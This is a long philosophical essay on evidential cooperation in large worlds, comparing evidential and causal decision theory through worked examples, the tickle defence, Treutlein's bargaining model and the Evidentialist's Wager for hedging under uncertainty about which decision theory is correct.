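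In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Adam Bales argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether an act is rationally permissible. Similarly, a patch of paint may be red on one reasonable way of making "red" precise and orange on another, with no further fact about which it is. Bales thinks that EDT and CDT are each one way of making "rationally permissible" precise. The answer is clear when they agree, as they do about studying for an exam, but indeterminate when they disagree, as they do in the two-world example. A pluralist can therefore say that someone who refuses to cooperate isn't definitely wrong, but she has to say the same about someone who cooperates.

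A different kind of pluralist might apply different standards to different cases, so that she could smoke in the lesion case and cooperate with her copy. But she would need a reason for applying one standard to the lesion case and another to the copy, which is what DiGiovanni was looking for.

Someone who accepts Bales's view still has to choose. She can rule out an act if another is at least as good on both theories and better on one. This doesn't help in the two-world example, because each act is better on one theory. She could instead add up how much each theory favours each act. EDT favours cooperating by 3(p − q) − 1 and CDT favours refusing by 1, so she would cooperate only if p − q were greater than 2/3. This assumes that the two ways of making "permissible" precise deserve equal weight and that we can measure both on the same scale, neither of which is obvious. On these assumptions,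 she should cooperate with an exact copy but not with a counterpart for whom p is 0.8 and q is 0.3.

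## What must be true of distant counterparts

Even if the refuser adopts EDT, she still has no reason to cooperate with anyone, because the probabilities in the two-world example, 0.8 and 0.3, are so far only assumptions. If she has no counterparts, or her choice gives her no evidence about them, or they can't do anything to promote her values, she should refuse under EDT, just as under CDT.

### The arithmetic with many counterparts

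Let N be the number of your counterparts, b the value to you of each one's cooperating, and c what cooperating costs you. Let d be the amount by which a counterpart is more likely to cooperate given that you do than given that you refuse. In the two-world example, N is 1 and d is p − q. Expected values add up even if the counterparts' choices are correlated with one another, so EDT recommends cooperating when

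N × b × d > c

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) relies on a vast or infinite universe for a large N, as Oesterheld does. b is positive only if you care about what happens in places you will never see, and agents there can guess what someone like you values. You must also be able to guess what they value, or your sacrifice won't be the kind of act you hope they will perform.

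Suppose you have a million counterparts, each one's cooperation is worth 0.01 units to you, and cooperating loses you 1 unit. If d is 0.001, cooperating brings an expected 10 units and you should do it. If d is 0.00005, it brings an expected 0.5 units and you should refuse. These cases are hard to tell apart by intuition, because in both your choice is very little evidence about any one counterpart.

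You may only know that d lies between −0.0001 and 0.001. Cooperating then leaves you between 2 units worse off and 9 units better off, and EDT gives no answer until you pick a number from the range or add a rule for ranges. If d is negative, as it would be if your counterparts tended to do the opposite of what you do, you lose 1 unit by cooperating, and your cooperation is also evidence that they are less likely to cooperate. A large N doesn't help, since it multiplies a negative d just as much as a positive one. If N is infinite, the total value may be infinite whatever you do, so you would have to compare something else, such as averages.

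### Counterparts who share your values

The formula leaves out some of the agents your choice may be evidence about. Elsewhere in a large universe there are probably agents who share your values, and if they cooperate when you do, each of them also gives up c of what you value. Suppose there are M of them, and that each is more likely to cooperate by e given that you do. If you care about their worlds as much as your own, you should cooperate when

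N × b × d > c × (1 + M × e)

Let N and M both be a million, b be 3, c be 1 and d be 0.01. The left side is then 30,000. If e is also 0.01, the right side is 10,001 and you should cooperate. If e is 0.05, the right side is 50,001 and you should refuse. A universe ten times as large would multiply both sides by almost exactly ten, so neither answer would change. A universe's size can make up for a weak correlation only if few of the agents you are correlated with share your values.

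Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reaches a similar condition in a more general model. The benefit that other kinds of agents would bring to your values has to outweigh the loss that agents of your own kind would accept, with each kind weighted by how common you think it is. Your own sacrifice in your own world is a negligible part of the total.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that humans can meet a condition like this. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He has since written that his scepticism "basically holds up". Jim reached a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* and thinks DiGiovanni argues for it better.

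A defender of ECL could reply that the argument for cooperating is abstract and has the same form whether an agent cares about art or about suffering. Both agents might then respond to it in the same way, and e would be no larger than d. But the decision to give something up also depends on how much the loss hurts, and people who love the same things are more likely to feel alike about that. I find it hard to believe that e and d are equal, though I can't say how much they differ.

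The same problem affects exact copies, which otherwise look like the safest case. An exact copy of you has your values, so if you both care about the same things wherever they happen, any action of yours that is worth 3 to your copy is also worth 3 to you. You sacrifice nothing by taking it, and the two of you have nothing to trade. The two-world dilemma arises between copies only if their values refer to themselves, for example if each wants people to remember her and not her double. Altruists who want to make the universe better usually don't have values like that.

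### When your reasons already tell you everything

Even a correlation with agents who have different values may disappear when you think about it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, you feel a tickle in your left little finger whenever the million is in the opaque box. Once you notice whether the tickle is there, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

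Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something like this tickle. If some common factor explains both her choice and the prediction, it has to influence her choice through her beliefs and desires, because these are what she chooses by. Write T for a full description of her beliefs and desires (a "metatickle"), A for an act and S for a state of the world. If she knows T, then

P(S given A and T) = P(S given T)

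This is why the EDT agent in the example of generous and stingy pairs refused when she knew the temperament she shared with her counterpart. Her d is zero, so she would refuse however many counterparts she had.

This defence is a bigger problem for EDT cooperators than for others. An FDT agent never counted a correlation that came from temperament as a reason to cooperate. A UDT agent who conditions evidentially may still count it, because she chooses her policy using a prior that doesn't yet include what she has learned about herself.

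Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would always lead an EDT agent to the causal answer. In his model, she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better, and this tells her more about herself. He assumed that d shrinks to zero as she becomes certain what she will do. Suppose, for example, that d is 2x(1 − x), where x is the probability she gives to refusing. She leans towards cooperating as long as d is above 1/3. If she starts out undecided, with x and d both at 0.5, x falls to about 0.21, where d is 1/3 and the two acts look equally good. She stops there, fairly confident that she will cooperate but not certain. She becomes certain that she will refuse only if x starts above about 0.79.

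Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks why she should stop thinking there. Her choice is still evidence about her counterpart, so she may have more to learn about herself. In his model, d keeps shrinking as she deliberates, however undecided she is. An agent facing Newcomb's problem may lean towards one box at first, but she switches once the correlation is weak enough and ends up certain that she will take both. In the two-world example, she would refuse once d fell below 1/3. With a million counterparts worth 0.01 each, and ignoring agents who share her values, she would refuse only once d fell below 0.0001, so deliberation would have to remove nearly all of the correlation.

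Lewis granted that a fully rational agent who knows herself completely can't face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also guide people who don't know exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that every decision theory requires more than people can manage, and that we should compare theories in their best versions. This is a fair way to compare theories, but it doesn't help an actual person decide whether to cooperate, because she doesn't know herself completely and so her d may not be zero.

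Huttegger also accepts that his reconciliation has limits. He says an agent acts with "integrity" if only her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses determine her choice. Someone who thinks Newcomb's predictor understands her better than she understands herself doesn't expect to act with integrity, and she may end up taking one box. He finds this position uncomfortable, and it would be just as uncomfortable for a cooperator. If her d came only from hidden influences on her choice, her reason to cooperate would weaken as she better understood why she wanted to.

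Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, shows that Huttegger's model doesn't make EDT and CDT agree in every case. In her example, Death has predicted whether Tereza will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he waits in the city where he expects her. Survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Once she leans towards one city, causal reasoning favours the other. Under one sophisticated form of CDT, she settles on fleeing with probability 0.474 if Death is 99% reliable. But in Huttegger's model, if her two conditional probabilities approach each other at the same speed, she ends up certain that she will stay. This disagreement doesn't help the cooperator, because the two-world example has the structure of Newcomb's problem, where Khan agrees that Huttegger's model leads to the causal answer.

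The tickle defence may not apply to an exact copy at all. Suppose you know all your beliefs and desires and are still only 70% sure that you will cooperate. You are then 70% sure that your copy will cooperate, but 100% sure that it will if you do. So d is 1 as long as you have any uncertainty about your own choice. Once you are certain, the probability of your copy's act given the option you have ruled out is no longer defined in the standard way. Huttegger handles such cases by looking at nearby ones in which the agent is almost certain, and with an exact copy d is 1 in all of those too.

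Richard Jeffrey answered that a prisoner who knows his decision already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting, so the act itself gives him almost no further evidence. This is plausible if he could slip at the last minute and act against his decision without the other prisoner making the same slip. But an exact deterministic copy would make the same slip. Even if it wouldn't, a cooperator can reply that she was asking what to decide, and that her decision is still evidence of what her copy decides.

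A counterpart who only resembles you falls somewhere in between. If you are alike because you are both generous, you can find out that you are generous before you choose, and d will shrink. But if you are alike because you would both follow the same long argument to the same conclusion, you may not know the conclusion until you finish the argument, and reaching it then gives you new information about both yourself and your counterpart.

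### Estimating a correlation nobody can observe

We normally check a conditional probability by looking at cases in which the condition holds, but nobody can do this for distant counterparts. The same difficulty arises even between agents who can meet. Suppose Alice refuses to cooperate because she thinks Bob would refuse if she cooperated, when in fact he would have cooperated. Her estimate is wrong, but nothing happens to show her that. Two careful agents can agree about everything they have observed and still disagree about what their choices are evidence for.

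The evidence has to come from people we can observe. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* uses voting as an example. One vote almost never decides an election, but a voter may reason that people who share her views have a similar tendency to vote, so her decision is evidence about whether many of them will turn out. This reasoning is familiar, and we can compare it with actual turnout. But the voter's decision is correlated with the decisions of people who want the same result as she does. The example therefore fits DiGiovanni's worry better than it fits ECL, which needs a correlation with people who want something else.

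A simple calculation shows how much you might learn from your own choice. Suppose you are trying to estimate what fraction of agents in your position cooperate, you think every fraction equally likely, and you regard yourself as a typical member of the group. If you have seen n others choose, your own choice shifts your estimate by

d = 1 / (n + 3)

With no observations, d is 1/3, which is the break-even point in the two-world example. After 17 observations it is 1/20, and after 997 it is 1/1000. So d can be fairly large when you know almost nothing about your counterparts, but studying agents like them makes it smaller. If there are enough counterparts, even 1/1000 might suffice. The calculation also assumes that you are typical, which the tickle defence challenges because you know your own reasons but not those of your counterparts.

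Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, use a near-copy to illustrate how one agent's choice can be evidence about another's. If a counterpart faces the same problem as you and its brain works almost exactly as yours does, ordinary knowledge of how brains work supports a high d, and we don't need to observe that particular brain. This support is weaker for agents less like you, but they are also more likely to have different values, and so you might have something to trade with them.

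Finnveden has written most about what ECL would mean in practice. His *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) starts from the principle that we should benefit the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours. Because it requires only that decisions might correlate, the principle is a good way to find candidates, but it doesn't give the size of d. In another post from that year, Finnveden asks when an EDT agent would look for evidence about correlations. The two-world example gives part of an answer. If you think d is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0, its average is 0.25, so you refuse. If you could learn the true value, you would cooperate when it was 0.5 and gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so finding out is worth 0.25 to you on average. This is safe only if you don't also learn what your counterpart will do.

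More recent work has not settled these numbers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017, since updated) lists eight posts by Finnveden from 2023, two by Nguyen and Aldred from 2024, and a podcast interview with Oesterheld from 2025. The center did some of the research on ECL but says the topic isn't currently one of its priorities.

### Choosing a compromise without talking

The two-world example allows only one way to cooperate. Real agents would have to decide how much to do for each set of values, without being able to discuss it. Oesterheld suggested that everyone could maximise a sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, after putting them on a common scale. Treutlein shows that cooperators do need to maximise the same weighted sum, because otherwise they could all do better. But he argues against choosing the weights by a general rule, such as giving every utility function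 the same variance, because this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated.

He therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem. Each player lives in a separate universe and has a "type", made up of her values and circumstances. She knows her own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. He assumes that her total value is the sum of the value she gets from each universe. This assumption suits someone who wants as much total welfare as possible, but not someone who cares about average welfare across all the universes.

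Treutlein thinks agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. For example, if two agents can divide 10 units and would otherwise get nothing, they take 5 each. If one of them would have had 4 anyway, she gets 7 and the other gets 3. Because a few plausible axioms support this solution, agents who can't communicate might each expect the others to choose it.

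He also needs a notion of equilibrium that allows for cooperation. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium of his model, every player pursues only her own values in her own universe, so he uses Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium instead. This is a set of beliefs about everyone's acts on which any act a player might choose has the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. In the two-world example, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each agent is sure that they will both cooperate and regards her own refusal, however unlikely, as evidence that the other refuses too. But mutual refusal is also a dependency equilibrium if each regards her own choice as no evidence about the other's.

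Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players, without making others worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperators can therefore have mutually consistent beliefs, but so many outcomes qualify that the result doesn't show that anyone has good grounds for those beliefs.

The model is more informative about how large the gains could be. Suppose there are two types with equal resources, and the value of spending on either type's goals grows with the square root of the amount. Let r be the probability each type gives to another player's being of the other type. If both types follow the best symmetric compromise, the results are:

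| r | Share spent on the other type's goals | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain falls roughly with the square of r, because agents who think the other type is rarer both expect less help and give less. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of spending, since the first units spent on a neglected goal then do much more good. He argues that the same probabilities can also account for doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate. Someone with serious doubts should therefore expect to gain very little if value grows with the square root of spending.

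In the model, the bargaining solution depends on what agents would do without a compromise. Nobody actually bargains in ECL, so it isn't clear what this fallback is. Each agent might pursue her own values, or each might choose a fallback that strengthens her bargaining position. Treutlein shows that the second option can leave some agents worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. A subgroup might also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. Whether any compromise can rule this out depends on how the remaining agents would respond.

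These gaps affect the original arithmetic, because b and c depend on which compromise everyone follows. In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) imagines a mystical brand X that makes its bearers cooperate with one another, but not with bearers of an otherwise identical brand Y. Agents who all accepted ECL but settled on different compromises could similarly miss some of the gains.

### A reason that depends on others accepting it

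You cooperate because your counterpart probably will if you do, but if she reasons as you do, she cooperates only because you probably will. Armstrong notes that two evidential agents can cooperate if they believe they are likely to reach the same decision, whereas cooperating with a causal decision theorist, who won't cooperate in return, would be foolish. So the argument for cooperating seems to be good for each agent only if the others find it convincing.

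The argument for cooperating isn't circular, because you can use it without assuming that it is good. You need the premise that your counterpart responds to the argument as you do, which can be true even if you both reject it. Two mathematicians who find the same mistake in a proof think just as much alike as two who both accept it. You can therefore estimate how similar your responses are first, and then work out whether that similarity makes cooperating worthwhile.

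The circle would be vicious if you raised your estimate of d because everyone would be better off with all the estimates high, since the benefits of a correlation aren't evidence that it exists.

A less serious problem is that your counterpart's response depends on her own estimate of d. If you both put it at 0.5, you both cooperate. If you both put it at 0.2, you both refuse, even if you reasoned in exactly the same way, and neither of you learns that you could have done better. If you put it at 0.5 and she puts it at 0.2, you lose 1 and get nothing. Drivers face a similar problem, since each has a reason to keep left only if the others do. Nobody thinks this makes keeping left irrational, but drivers can see which side others are using, while you can't observe what your counterpart does.

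Your only evidence about how distant counterparts would respond to the evidential argument is how you and other people on Earth respond to it. In the PhilPapers survey, 21% of decision theorists favoured taking one box. This is a crude guide to how agents elsewhere think, and some one-boxers have other reasons for their answer. But if about a fifth of your counterparts would respond to the argument exactly as you do, and the rest would do the same thing whatever you chose, d would be about 0.2. With one counterpart, you would give up 1 for an expected gain of 0.6, so you should refuse. With two, the expected gain would be 1.2, so you should cooperate unless agents who share your values would also give up more than 0.2.

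## Acting under uncertainty about the right theory

Someone who refuses to cooperate may accept these calculations but reply that they matter only to followers of EDT, and she thinks CDT is right. But she probably isn't certain of that, since some able philosophers know all her arguments and still favour EDT. If she thinks EDT has even a one in ten chance of being right, she might have a reason to cooperate without first settling the dispute.

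MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends even if she is far more confident in CDT. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should hedge, which means giving a theory more weight when more is at stake on it.
2. We can measure what is at stake on EDT and on CDT on the same scale.
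3. She is altruistic, so she cares about good outcomes wherever they happen.
4. Many other agents' choices correlate with hers.

If the last two premises are true, her choice is evidence about a great many outcomes she cares about, so the stakes are higher according to EDT but not according to CDT.

The paper's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in the boxes. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. On EDT, one-boxing saves an expected 9.9 lives and two-boxing 1.1, a difference of 8.8. On CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing.

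Suppose your credence in EDT is only 1%. The weighted stakes are then 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for two-boxing, so you should take both boxes unless the stakes on EDT are at least 11.25 times larger. Correlated agents could make them that large. If each faces a similar problem and is 1 percentage point more likely to one-box given that you do, each adds 0.088 lives to the stakes on EDT, so 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, because Earth alone could sustain an estimated 10¹⁶ future lives.

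The same reasoning works in the two-world example if you have 100 counterparts instead of one. Each one's cooperation is worth 3 to you, and each is more likely to cooperate by 0.5 given that you do. On EDT, cooperating is better by 100 × 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 149. On CDT, it is worse by 1. With 10% credence in EDT and the rest in CDT, the weighted difference is

0.1 × 149 − 0.9 × 1 = 14

and you should cooperate. If x is your credence in EDT, the difference is 149x − (1 − x) = 150x − 1, which reaches zero when x is 1/150, or about 0.67%. With a single counterpart it would be 1.5x − 1, and you would have to be more than two-thirds confident in EDT before cooperating.

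### Reasons to hedge

Suppose the transparent box holds $980,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a 99% reliable prediction. Both choices are worth $990,000 according to EDT, while CDT favours taking both boxes by $980,000. Even someone 90% confident in EDT should apparently take both, because she loses nothing by EDT's standard. If the transparent box is empty instead, CDT is indifferent and EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000, so even someone 90% confident in CDT should take one box. Neither theory can explain both judgments, since each is indifferent in one case.

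Hedging also seems to explain why people's judgments change with the stakes. In one case, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected you to take it alone. In a second case, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million and a stick of gum. MacAskill and colleagues find it intuitive to take one box in the first case and both in the second. In a study they ran with coauthors, people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT than according to CDT.

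*Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) uses the same idea to reconcile two well-known intuitions. Most people think you should smoke in the Smoking Lesion, as CDT recommends. But most also think you shouldn't press a button that kills all psychopaths if probably only a psychopath would press it. CDT recommends pressing it if you are now confident that you aren't a psychopath. Someone who hedges between CDT and EDT can accept both intuitions if the stakes according to EDT are higher in the second case.

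The intuitions about gum may have a simpler explanation. A commenter on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, a forum summary of MacAskill's approach, suggests that we can't really imagine a perfect predictor. When the transparent box holds a million doses, even a one-in-a-million chance of error makes two-boxing better on EDT, because it saves about two more lives in expectation and gives up only a stick of gum. An EDT agent would therefore take both boxes without hedging. A defender of hedging could replace the gum with ten thousand doses. EDT then recommends one-boxing if the predictor is right more than about 99.5% of the time, so a tiny doubt about the predictor can't explain why someone still feels sure about taking both.

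MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Reading it costs $5, and you will forget it after choosing between the boxes of medicine. If you should simply follow the correct theory, you shouldn't buy the book, because by either theory's standard it is better to choose correctly without it and save the $5. But it seems reckless not to spend $5 when lives depend on your choice. So there seems to be a sense of "should" that takes account of your uncertainty about decision theory.

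It is hard to say in what sense you ought to hedge between decision theories. People who hedge between moral theories can say that the correct moral theory determines what you morally should do, and that your uncertainty affects what you rationally should do. But decision theories are already about what you rationally should do. MacAskill and colleagues leave this problem open, and defend only the claim that if you ought to hedge, you should generally act as EDT recommends.

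### Comparing stakes across theories

Stakes are hard to compare across ethical theories. Suppose you are torn between a theory on which you should push one man off a bridge to save five others and a theory that forbids it. You can't work out from either theory whether saving the five matters more on the first than not pushing the man does on the second. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. A life is worth the same on either theory, so we can use one set of values for both.

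If your values come from a moral view you already hold, that view provides the numerical values. If we have to derive them from your preferences, Joyce's representation theorem can help. Evidential and causal supposition give different results when you suppose that you cooperate, but the same results when you suppose something that must be true, such as that it will either rain or not. We can therefore derive your values from preferences that both theories share.

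Someone might object that this comparison favours EDT. Suppose we compare total and average utilitarianism by assuming that they agree about the stakes in a world with one person. In a world with a thousand people, giving everyone an extra unit of welfare then matters a thousand times more on the total view, so anyone who hedges will nearly always follow it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their comparison can also give EDT the lower stakes. Suppose the transparent box holds $10,000 for a good charity, and the opaque box may hold $20,000 for it. Your evil twin, whose choice always matches yours, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin's presence lowers the stakes on EDT from $9,600 to $4,800 but leaves them at $10,000 on CDT.

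This answers the charge that EDT always wins, but the comparison is still open to doubt, because two theories can agree about what a life is worth without settling how bad it is to fall short by each theory's standard. Suppose missing a unit of expected value on EDT counts for a hundredth as much as missing one on CDT. In the example with 100 counterparts, the weighted difference becomes 0.1 × 1.49 − 0.9, or about −0.75, and you should refuse. This exchange rate looks arbitrary, but the theories' agreement about value doesn't rule it out.

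*Metanormative Regress* (Tarsney 2019) mentions other ways to put theories on one scale, such as equalizing the range or variance of their values. If we equalized the ranges for this choice alone, the two acts would differ in value by the same amount under each theory. An agent would then follow whichever theory she found more probable, however many counterparts she had, so a refuser would keep refusing until her credence in EDT passed 50%.

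### Small credences and large numbers

With a million counterparts instead of 100, you should cooperate if your credence in EDT is above one in 1.5 million. Hardly anyone could reasonably claim to be that sure of CDT. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet, and you hand it over because you can't rule out that he is telling the truth.

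MacAskill replies in the forum discussion that this is a general problem for anyone who takes uncertainty about norms into account. If you think a decision theory should handle Pascal's mugging by limiting how much extreme stakes can count, you should apply a similar limit when you weigh decision theories. This is consistent, but it can change the wager's result. Suppose the stakes on any theory count for at most 50 units. With 10% credence in EDT, you still cooperate, since 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 = 4.1. With 1% credence, you refuse, since 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 = −0.49, and adding more counterparts makes no difference.

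Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects more generally to arguments that give an implausible claim a small probability without much new evidence and then let its high stakes decide what we should do. We can nearly always think of more claims of this kind, just as critics of Pascal's wager can think of many gods who would punish belief in Pascal's God. The objection isn't very damaging to the credence in EDT, because serious arguments and about a fifth of the surveyed decision theorists support EDT. It is more worrying for estimates of how many counterparts you have and how strongly they correlate with you, because nobody can observe either.

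A refuser could avoid the wager by giving EDT no credence, on the grounds that a theory is certainly false if it ever gives clearly bad advice, such as paying to avoid free information. But by this standard she would also have to give up CDT, which sometimes recommends buying boxes at a predictable loss. She also has to consider other acausal theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that credence in FDT supports the wager in the same way, although FDT counts only counterparts whose choices depend on the same procedure as hers.

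### When the universe is infinite

An infinite universe may contain infinitely many exact copies of you. This makes the sums harder to interpret, although more copies might seem to strengthen the wager. In the medical example, your copies save infinitely many lives whether they all one-box or all take both boxes, so by ordinary arithmetic EDT no longer gives you a reason to prefer one-boxing.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the wager still works under a rule by Frank Arntzenius, which builds on work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. You take ever larger regions centred on yourself and calculate each act's expected value within each region. One act is better than another if it has the higher expected value in every region above some size.

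For example, suppose a region contains n counterparts like those in the example with 100. With 10% credence in EDT, the weighted difference is 0.15n − 1, so cooperating is better in any region with at least seven counterparts. With 0.1% credence, it takes 667. Since the regions grow without limit, any credence above zero is eventually enough. The exchange rate between the theories no longer matters either, because the stakes on EDT grow with the regions while those on CDT stay the same. Anyone already worried about tiny credences will find this harder to accept than the finite version.

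The rule also conflicts with Pareto, an attractive principle which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and everyone is equally well off in both. Suppose we move people so that those whom correlated agents might save are all farther from you than those whom agents who do the opposite might save. Nobody's welfare changes, but the rule now recommends two-boxing. Amanda Askell has shown that if we keep Pareto and some other plausible assumptions, many infinite worlds are incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that if you want to avoid widespread incomparability, you will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

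### Agents who do the opposite

Some agents may tend to refuse when you cooperate. If you had 100 of these counterparts and 100 who tend to cooperate when you do, the evidence would cancel out, and cooperating would be worse by 1 on both theories. Agents who choose as you do but want the opposite of what you want, like the evil twin, could have the same effect.

MacAskill and colleagues think it is a standard inductive inference to expect more correlated agents than anti-correlated ones, unless you have reason to think you are special. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If anti-correlated agents outnumbered correlated ones, EDT would recommend two-boxing in the medical example, but the stakes would still be higher under EDT and would still determine what you should do.

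The point about coincidence doesn't answer the objection by itself. One critic pointed out that your choice depends on what you expect, and you can know that the numbers aren't equal but have no idea which kind of agent is in the majority. Suppose the correlated agents either outnumber the others by 100 or fall short by 100, and you think both equally likely. The expected surplus is zero, so the wager gives you no reason to cooperate. If you are 51% confident that the correlated agents are in the majority, the expected surplus is 2, and the weighted difference at 10% credence in EDT is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 = −0.7. But if the surplus or shortfall is a million, the same 51% gives an expected surplus of 20,000 and a weighted difference of 1,999.1. In a large enough universe, even a slight reason to expect more correlated agents is therefore enough for the wager to favor cooperating.

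You do seem to have such a reason, because you know of at least one agent who has your values and reasons as you do (yourself), and of none who reasons the same way but has the opposite values. The critic later accepted that the two kinds of agent are probably not evenly balanced.

This helps the wager in the medical example more than it helps the case for cooperating with distant counterparts. An agent elsewhere who shares your concern for saving lives does more good by your standards if she one-boxes. But when agents who share your values cooperate in the two-world example, they give up some of what you value. If these losses are large enough, EDT also recommends refusing, so the wager gives a committed causalist a second reason to refuse.

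### Whether the hedging rule is causal or evidential

The wager multiplies the stakes on each theory by your credence in it and adds up the results. A causal hedger uses the same credence in EDT for every act. An evidential hedger uses her credence conditional on each act, which could vary between acts if, for example, she trusts her instincts and takes cooperating as a sign that EDT is right. If your choice is no evidence about which theory is right, the two kinds of hedger agree, and both cooperate in the example with 100 counterparts. So the wager doesn't rely on EDT's rule to justify following EDT, and it can persuade someone who chooses causally at the higher level.

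MacAskill uses hedging to argue for the causal approach. A causal hedger with a small credence in EDT gives the same answers as EDT in the cases people often cite to support it, so those cases no longer favour choosing evidentially at the higher level. He also describes a case in which an evidential hedger takes both boxes even though two-boxers have the lower average return, so the argument from success doesn't clearly favour evidential hedging either.

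The hedging rule still needs a justification, and neither CDT nor EDT supplies one. In the two-world example, CDT recommends against becoming a hedger for the same reason it recommends against adopting EDT, and EDT recommends following EDT. A defender of the wager therefore has to appeal to a further rule from outside both theories. The main support for that rule is our judgments about boxes of medicine and gum, and DiGiovanni would ask for the reasons behind those judgments before letting them count.

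### Uncertainty at every level

You may also be unsure how to hedge. Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, you act on whichever theory you consider most probable. With 10% credence in EDT, you would refuse under this rule but cooperate under the weighted sum. To choose between these rules, you seem to need a third-order rule, and if you are unsure about that, a fourth-order one. Lin suggests that you may stop when further thought is no longer obviously worthwhile, but this doesn't remove the regress, which would arise even for an agent who could think instantly and without effort. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that someone will solve it.

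Philip Trammell has proved that the answers sometimes converge as you go up the levels. As Tarsney explains, the result requires that at each level you take only finitely many rules seriously, and that each rule gives every act a numerical value. That value must also lie strictly between the highest and lowest values the act receives at the level below. Even then, convergence may require going beyond all the finite levels. Guaranteeing convergence without going beyond them requires stronger assumptions, including that the same rules are correct at every level and that small changes in the values they use produce only small changes in their results.

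Suppose, for example, that refusing is worth 0, and cooperating is worth 149 if EDT is right and −1 if CDT is right. You are undecided between two hedging rules. One takes the weighted average, which gives 14. The other, more cautious, takes the midpoint between that average and the worst case, which gives 6.5. Applying the same two rules to these results gives 10.25 and about 8.4, and applying them again gives about 9.3 and 8.8. The values approach 9, which is more than the 0 for refusing, so you can conclude that you should cooperate without deciding which rule is right.

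But suppose the second rule doesn't compromise and always gives an act its worst possible value, −1. Even if you give this rule only 1% credence at each level, each step pulls the average slightly closer to −1. After 270 further steps the average falls below zero, and you should refuse. Adding a rule that always uses the best possible value wouldn't help, because the range of possible answers would then never shrink. Tarsney objects that My Favourite Theory doesn't compromise either, and that many moral theories don't give acts numerical values. Trammell's result is therefore not a general solution. It also concerns uncertainty about how to respond to risk, and Trammell sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT.

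Tarsney proposes to stop the regress at the second level. He argues that at least one rule must apply to you whatever you believe about it. If every rule applied only when you were certain of it or had a higher rule for handling your doubts, an agent with doubts at every level could never choose rationally, which he finds unacceptable. His candidate is the "enkratic principle", which says that your choices must fit your beliefs about what you have reason to do. For the sake of argument, he takes this to mean choosing the act with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", or strength of the reasons in its favour. On his view, you may act on this principle without first defending it against rivals.

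This seems to require someone to follow a rule even if she has good evidence that it is false. Tarsney replies that a person is rational when her choices fit her beliefs about the reasons for each act, not her beliefs about rationality. Any account of rationality also applies to people who reject it, so anyone who offers one has to accept a similar implication.

Tarsney designed his solution mainly for uncertainty between moral theories, and it gives little help to someone who is unsure about EDT. She needs probabilities to calculate an act's expected choiceworthiness, and EDT and CDT disagree about which ones to use. Tarsney accepts that on his view the norms of rationality can't guide us through doubts about rationality itself. The refuser doesn't need the wager, whichever probabilities are right. If the principle that applies to everyone uses causal probabilities, she should refuse however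 unsure she is, and if it uses conditional ones, she should cooperate whenever EDT recommends it.

Nozick avoided the regress differently, by proposing in 1993 that CDT and EDT both have force and that we should weight them by how much force each has instead of by how likely each is to be right. This gives a single theory that takes both kinds of expected value into account, so someone who accepts it has no uncertainty to hedge. But a person can doubt Nozick's theory as easily as EDT, and that doubt would start the regress again.

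### Acting on EDT without believing it

If the wager works, it gives you a reason to cooperate, but no evidence that EDT is true. Someone who cooperates with 100 counterparts because of the wager still has only 10% credence in EDT. She thinks it 90% likely that she is giving up 1 unit for a consideration that gives her no reason to act. This is coherent, just as it is coherent to buy fire insurance for a house you expect won't burn down.

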